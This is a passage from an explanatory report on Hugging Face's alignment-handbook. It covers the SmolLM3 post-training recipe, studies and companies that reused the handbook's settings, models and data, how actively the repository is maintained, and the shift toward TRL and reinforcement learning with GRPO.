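The next recipes were for SmolLM, Hugging Face's family of small language models. H4 published the recipe for SmolLM-Instruct v0.2 in August 2024 and the one for SmolLM2-Instruct in November. The recipe for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, followed on 24 July 2025 and is much more elaborate than Zephyr's.

SmolLM3 can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and the user switches between the two modes with a flag in the system prompt. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) says that the community lacked fully open recipes, with public datasets, for models of this kind. After pretraining and an extension to longer texts, the team trained the model in four steps:

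| Step | Data or ingredients | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mid-training | 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, repeated four times | Teach reasoning in general |
| SFT | 1.8 billion tokens, with and without reasoning traces, repeated four times | Teach both modes across many tasks |
| APO | Preference pairs for both modes | Improve the answers |
| Merging | The APO models and a long-context checkpoint | Restore performance on long texts |

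A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. The mid-training traces came from two public collections, OpenThoughts3 and part of an Nvidia dataset whose traces were generated by DeepSeek's R1. Mid-training used about 140 billion tokens in all, which made it by far the largest step in the recipe. Pretraining covered 11.2 trillion tokens in 24 days on 384 H100 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, mid-training would take about two weeks on one machine with eight H100s, whereas Zephyr's experiments took a few hours on 16 older GPUs.

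For SFT, the team combined 12 datasets without reasoning traces (1 billion tokens) and 10 with them (0.8 billion). Reasoning traces were scarce for some subjects, including everyday conversation and languages other than English. To fill the gaps, the team gave prompts from the datasets without traces to Qwen3-32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, and had it answer in reasoning mode. The team excluded user messages and the results of tool calls from the loss, so the model learned only from the assistant's text.

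The preference step used Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. For direct answers, the preference pairs came from the dataset behind Tülu 3. For reasoning, the team used Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones. Pairing answers this way requires no grading, but it relies on the assumption that the larger model's answer is always better.

Unlike DPO, APO sets a direction for each answer as well as widening the gap between them. TRL's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes two versions. `apo_zero` raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and suits a model whose own answers are worse than the chosen ones. `apo_down` lowers both, with more pressure on the rejected answer, and suits a model that is already better than its training data. SmolLM3 was learning from a model ten times its size, so it fits the first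 description. The `apo_zero` loss is:

```
loss = ( 1 − σ(β × chosen log-ratio) ) + σ(β × rejected log-ratio)
```

For a pair with Zephyr's average log-ratios (−45 for the chosen answer and −83 for the rejected one) and β = 0.1, the DPO loss is almost zero. The `apo_zero` loss is 0.989, just below its starting value of 1.0, because the chosen answer has become much less likely. Hugging Face reports that APO also gave higher benchmark scores than the alternatives it tested internally.

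The resulting model handled long texts worse than before. The team traced most of this to the reasoning mid-training, and the APO data was also limited to 24,000 tokens per example. Instead of training again, the team merged models by averaging their weights. It first combined several APO checkpoints into one "soup", then took a weighted average of the soup (0.9) and an earlier checkpoint that was good with long texts (0.1). The merge brought the score on RULER, a long-text benchmark, back to the base model's level for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

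Turning on reasoning raised SmolLM3's score from 9.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 15.2% to 30.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its score rose less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 35.7% to 41.7%. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, generally scored higher in both modes. The SmolLM3 scores compare two modes of the finished model, so they don't show how much each training step contributed.

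The release is missing at least one part of what its README calls the "full post-training recipe". In *short sft config*, a user named zhengwenzhen asked where to find the settings for a "short SFT" run that had produced the long-context model used in the merge. A member of the SmolLM team pointed to the main SFT configuration file, which labels the datasets without reasoning traces. The user replied that they meant a separate run, from a particular pretraining checkpoint to a model called "it-LC-expert", and asked how many examples or tokens it had used. The only further reply quoted the blog post's description of the merge and guessed at the procedure.

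The published SFT file therefore covers the main run in both modes, but not the extra run that produced the long-context checkpoint, which makes up a tenth of the final merge. The handbook's training scripts don't cover merging either, and the team used a separate library called MergeKit for it. Someone who has the long-context checkpoint can repeat the merge from the published proportions, but would have to guess the data and settings to retrain that checkpoint.

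## Who has used the handbook, and is it still maintained?

Researchers and companies have copied the handbook's training settings, run its scripts, and started from its models and datasets. Only the people who run the scripts need the repository to be maintained. Hugging Face still updates it occasionally, but last added a recipe in July 2025. In July 2026, the latest commit (a saved change to the code) was three months old.

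### Copying the settings

The best-known case is Tülu 2, which reused Zephyr's DPO settings almost unchanged for its 70-billion-parameter model. The team changed nearly everything else. They started from Llama 2 instead of Mistral 7B, mixed human-written and synthetic examples for SFT, and ran DPO with JAX, a Google library, instead of TRL. On Interconnects, Lambert reports that the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch of DPO and another 4 in the second. The third epoch added little. The team did only one run, which took several weeks, so nobody knows whether other settings would have worked better.

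Tülu 2 is stronger evidence for Zephyr's settings than for the handbook. H4 didn't release the handbook's training code until 10 November, and Lambert announced the model in late November, after those weeks of training. The Tülu 2 team probably took the settings from the Zephyr paper or directly from Lambert, who was on both teams.

Tülu 2 also used Zephyr's preference data, including the leaked TruthfulQA prompts. DPO sharply lowered both models' scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test.

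### Running the code

Two widely used research projects from 2024 built on the handbook's code. HarmBench, which tests whether models resist attempts to draw out harmful answers, used the code for adversarial training. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, based its training scripts on it.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study preference pairs whose two answers have almost the same score. Their method uses DPO on the clearer pairs and then SFT on the chosen answers from the close ones. For comparison, they ran SFT on all of UltraFeedback's chosen answers, following what they call "a popular Alignment-Handbook repository". The resulting Llama 3 8B model won 1.7% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, down from 10.2% for the starting model, which had only been through SFT on UltraChat. DPO raised the starting model's win rate to 16.8%.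 These results match H4's comparison of training stages for Zephyr.

Among companies, Argilla ran the handbook's DPO recipe for Notus, and Alvaro Bartolome, who worked there, contributed five commits to the repository.

dstack, which makes a tool for running AI jobs on cloud GPUs, published an example that downloads the repository, adds a custom configuration file and runs the SFT script. It trains Gemma 7B with QLoRA on two GPUs. This is a demonstration for dstack's users, so it isn't evidence that the company trained a model of its own this way.

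### Starting from the models and data

A researcher testing a new preference method needs an SFT model and preference pairs. The handbook's `zephyr-7b-sft-full` is a convenient SFT model. It is Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat-200k, H4's filtered version of UltraChat. Starting from it saves a training run and should make results easier to compare with other teams' results.

The comparison is valid only if everyone uses the same model. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) noted that there were "many versions" of `zephyr-7b-sft-full`. Some of them probably exist because H4 corrected the recipe in January 2024. To compare fairly with an earlier method called SPIN, the team chose the version whose MT-Bench scores matched those in the SPIN paper and identified it by its commit, c3160e9.

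Liu and colleagues' own method, Self-Contrast, needs no preference labels. The SFT model generates 32 or 64 answers to each prompt, and the team keeps the quarter least similar to the example answer. DPO then uses these as the rejected answers and the example answer as the chosen one. The team trained with another package, LLaMA-Factory, so they used the handbook's model and data but not its code.

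Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) also started from `zephyr-7b-sft-full` in *Spread Preference Annotation*. Their method, SPA, begins with 2,000 labelled pairs (3.3% of UltraFeedback) and then has the model judge its own answers to the remaining prompts. They compared SPA with a "Zephyr-7b-β" they had trained themselves. It differed from H4's model in using an SFT batch size of 128 instead of 512 and preference pairs from Argilla's cleaned version of UltraFeedback.

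Kim and colleagues reasonably made these changes so that both methods would use the same starting model and dataset. But their retrained Zephyr scored 6.87 on MT-Bench, below the 7.34 that H4 had reported for the original. SPA scored 6.94, which is also below the original's score. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger, at 21.1% to 10.0%.

The MT-Bench scores in these papers show how much a supposedly common baseline can vary:

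| Reported by | After SFT on UltraChat | After DPO on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | 6.64 | 7.34 |
| Kim and colleagues | 6.34 | 6.87 |
| Liu and colleagues | 5.90 | 6.64 |

Liu and colleagues' baseline scored the same after DPO as H4's model did before it. Liu and colleagues used only 16,000 preference pairs, which may explain part of the difference in the last column. The smaller number of pairs can't explain the 0.74-point spread among the SFT models, which is twice what H4 gained from one epoch of DPO in its own four-way comparison. Some of that spread may come from how each team generated answers, or from changes to GPT-4, the judge. Comparisons within each paper are still useful, but a score from one paper is a poor baseline for another.

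Papers also mix up details of the models. Pang and colleagues started one set of experiments from `mistral-7b-sft-beta`, the SFT model behind the original Zephyr, and listed its batch size as 128. The Zephyr paper gives 512, so they may have confused this model with the later checkpoint.

The same dataset may not suit every model equally well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on UltraChat-200k and then on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They estimated how much each pair helped the model on held-out preferences, and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Selecting pairs separately for each model improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data, while using only 50–64% of it. This is a reason to be careful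 about reusing Zephyr's data with a new base model, even when the rest of the recipe carries over.

### How active is the repository?

The handbook has depended heavily on Tunstall. By mid-2025, Hugging Face's repository had 103 commits by 29 people, and Tunstall had made 50 of them. The next most active contributors, Rasul and Beeching, had made six each. All but 13 of the commits were made before mid-2024.

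Interest in the handbook has outlasted its development. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, counted 5,172 stars on 12 May 2025 (users star a project to bookmark it or show approval). The count had reached 5,555 by about April 2026, according to an undated page on SourcePulse, another tracker, and 5,625 by July, with a gain of only 18 in the last 30 days.

The installable package was downloaded 137 times in one month in mid-2025, and Ecosyste.ms found no other packages that depended on it. More people use the code than these figures show, because the README tells users to install it from a copy of the repository. But the figures suggest that few people treat the handbook as a software library.

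The project has a large backlog of questions and bug reports for its size. GitHub showed 93 open issues in May 2025 and 91 a few months later. These counts include pull requests (proposed code changes), but at most 21 of the 79 pull requests could still have been open, so at least 70 of the 138 issues ever filed were unresolved. The average closing time of 15 days looks good only because it excludes issues that nobody closed.

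*Is huggingface/alignment-handbook still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from beam, a site that rates AI projects by their activity, dates the repository's last commit to 8 April 2026. An earlier beam page lists the last commit as one month ago, and SourcePulse lists it as "3 days ago". All three pages probably refer to the same commit but were captured at different times.

Beam's dates are more useful than its labels, which changed from "dying" on the earlier page to "stalling" in July, apparently without any new commit in between. "Lightly maintained" would be a fair description of the project, since someone was still changing the code in 2026 but Hugging Face had not announced a new recipe since SmolLM3.

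### Changing software and unkept promises

Between May and late July 2025, H4 updated the software that the handbook runs on. The installation instructions moved from Python 3.10 to 3.11 and from PyTorch 2.1.2 to 2.6.0. PyTorch is the framework that does the underlying computation, and its precise version is important for reproducibility, according to the README. The instructions also now specify an exact version of Flash Attention, a library that speeds up training.

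The update makes the handbook easier to run on current machines, but someone who follows the new instructions to retrain Zephyr won't have the environment that H4 used in January 2024. The older code is still in the repository's history, though the old software it needs may be hard to install. Anyone who publishes results from a handbook recipe should record the commit and the versions of PyTorch and TRL. Pang and colleagues link to the repository without naming a version, and dstack's example downloads whatever code is current.

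The recipes also depend on models that other companies control. Hugging Face's *Issues* page from June 2024 includes a report that the handbook's automated tests were failing because Mistral AI had restricted access to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. A second report, then open for almost four months, described a "major bug" in which the SFT and DPO scripts didn't apply the chat template. If that report was right, a user could have trained a model on wrongly formatted conversations without getting an error message.

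H4 has not delivered much of the teaching material it promised at launch. The README still listed a "chapters" folder in May 2025 but no longer did by late July. The folder may never have held much. *Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis from 30 June 2025, counted 1,329 lines of main Python code and 972 lines of main configuration files, but only one file, two lines long, in the format Hugging Face uses for course pages. In the July README, H4 still described itself as "working on a series of guides".

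Two of the promised techniques, reward modelling and rejection sampling, still have no scripts. The missing rejection sampling script matters more, because people can use TRL's reward model trainer directly.

### Where the work went

Much of the effort moved to TRL. Five of the nine people named in TRL's citation, including Tunstall and Beeching, also wrote the handbook. The release history of von Werra, Belkada and colleagues' *TRL* (2020) lists eight versions between 16 January and 30 March 2026, ending with version 1.0.0. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) says that the library began as a research codebase and now runs in production systems. It implements more than 75 post-training methods.

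This division of labour is sensible because a new method in TRL is available to everyone who uses the library, while a handbook recipe mainly helps people who want to train a similar model. But TRL's growth makes old recipes harder to maintain, because H4 has to update the handbook's scripts whenever TRL changes the functions they use.

The teaching also moved elsewhere, to Hugging Face's smol course, a practical introduction to aligning small models. It consists mostly of notebooks that combine explanations with code readers can run. Ecosyste.ms lists 6,441 stars and 2,288 forks (users' own copies of the repository) for the course, while the handbook had 454 forks at about the same time. Students may fork a course just to do its exercises, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference in use, but the course clearly reached many people who wanted to learn by doing.

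In October 2025, Hugging Face also published the Smol Training Playbook, a book-length account of how it trained SmolLM3. It explains the team's choices and describes what went wrong, which is close to what H4 had planned for the handbook's guides. Someone new to post-training would now do better to start with the course or the playbook, and use the handbook to look up the exact settings for a particular model.

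### The return of reinforcement learning

Post-training has also changed. Since the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, many of the largest gains in mathematics and coding have come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running the model's code. Lambert's (2026) lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, now cover RLVR alongside RLHF.

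A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model has no difference to learn from.

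The handbook has no script for GRPO. Its scripts train on fixed datasets, but GRPO generates and scores new answers throughout training, a compute-heavy loop that DPO removed. People who want to use GRPO can use TRL directly or a toolkit built on it. *AlignTune* (2026) presents one such toolkit, which can start a GRPO run on school mathematics problems from a short Python program. Users can choose between TRL and Unsloth, a library designed for faster training. In the paper's DPO comparison, Unsloth matched TRL's quality in less time.

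DPO is still in use, often as a stage before reinforcement learning, but researchers now have newer recipes to copy. One comes from Olmo 3, a fully open model family that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour, takes its DPO settings from Olmo 3 and trains with TRL. The main change was to cut the maximum length of each example from 8,192 tokens to 2,048. This left 87% of responses complete and made training nine times faster, so each run took five hours on six Nvidia B200 GPUs.
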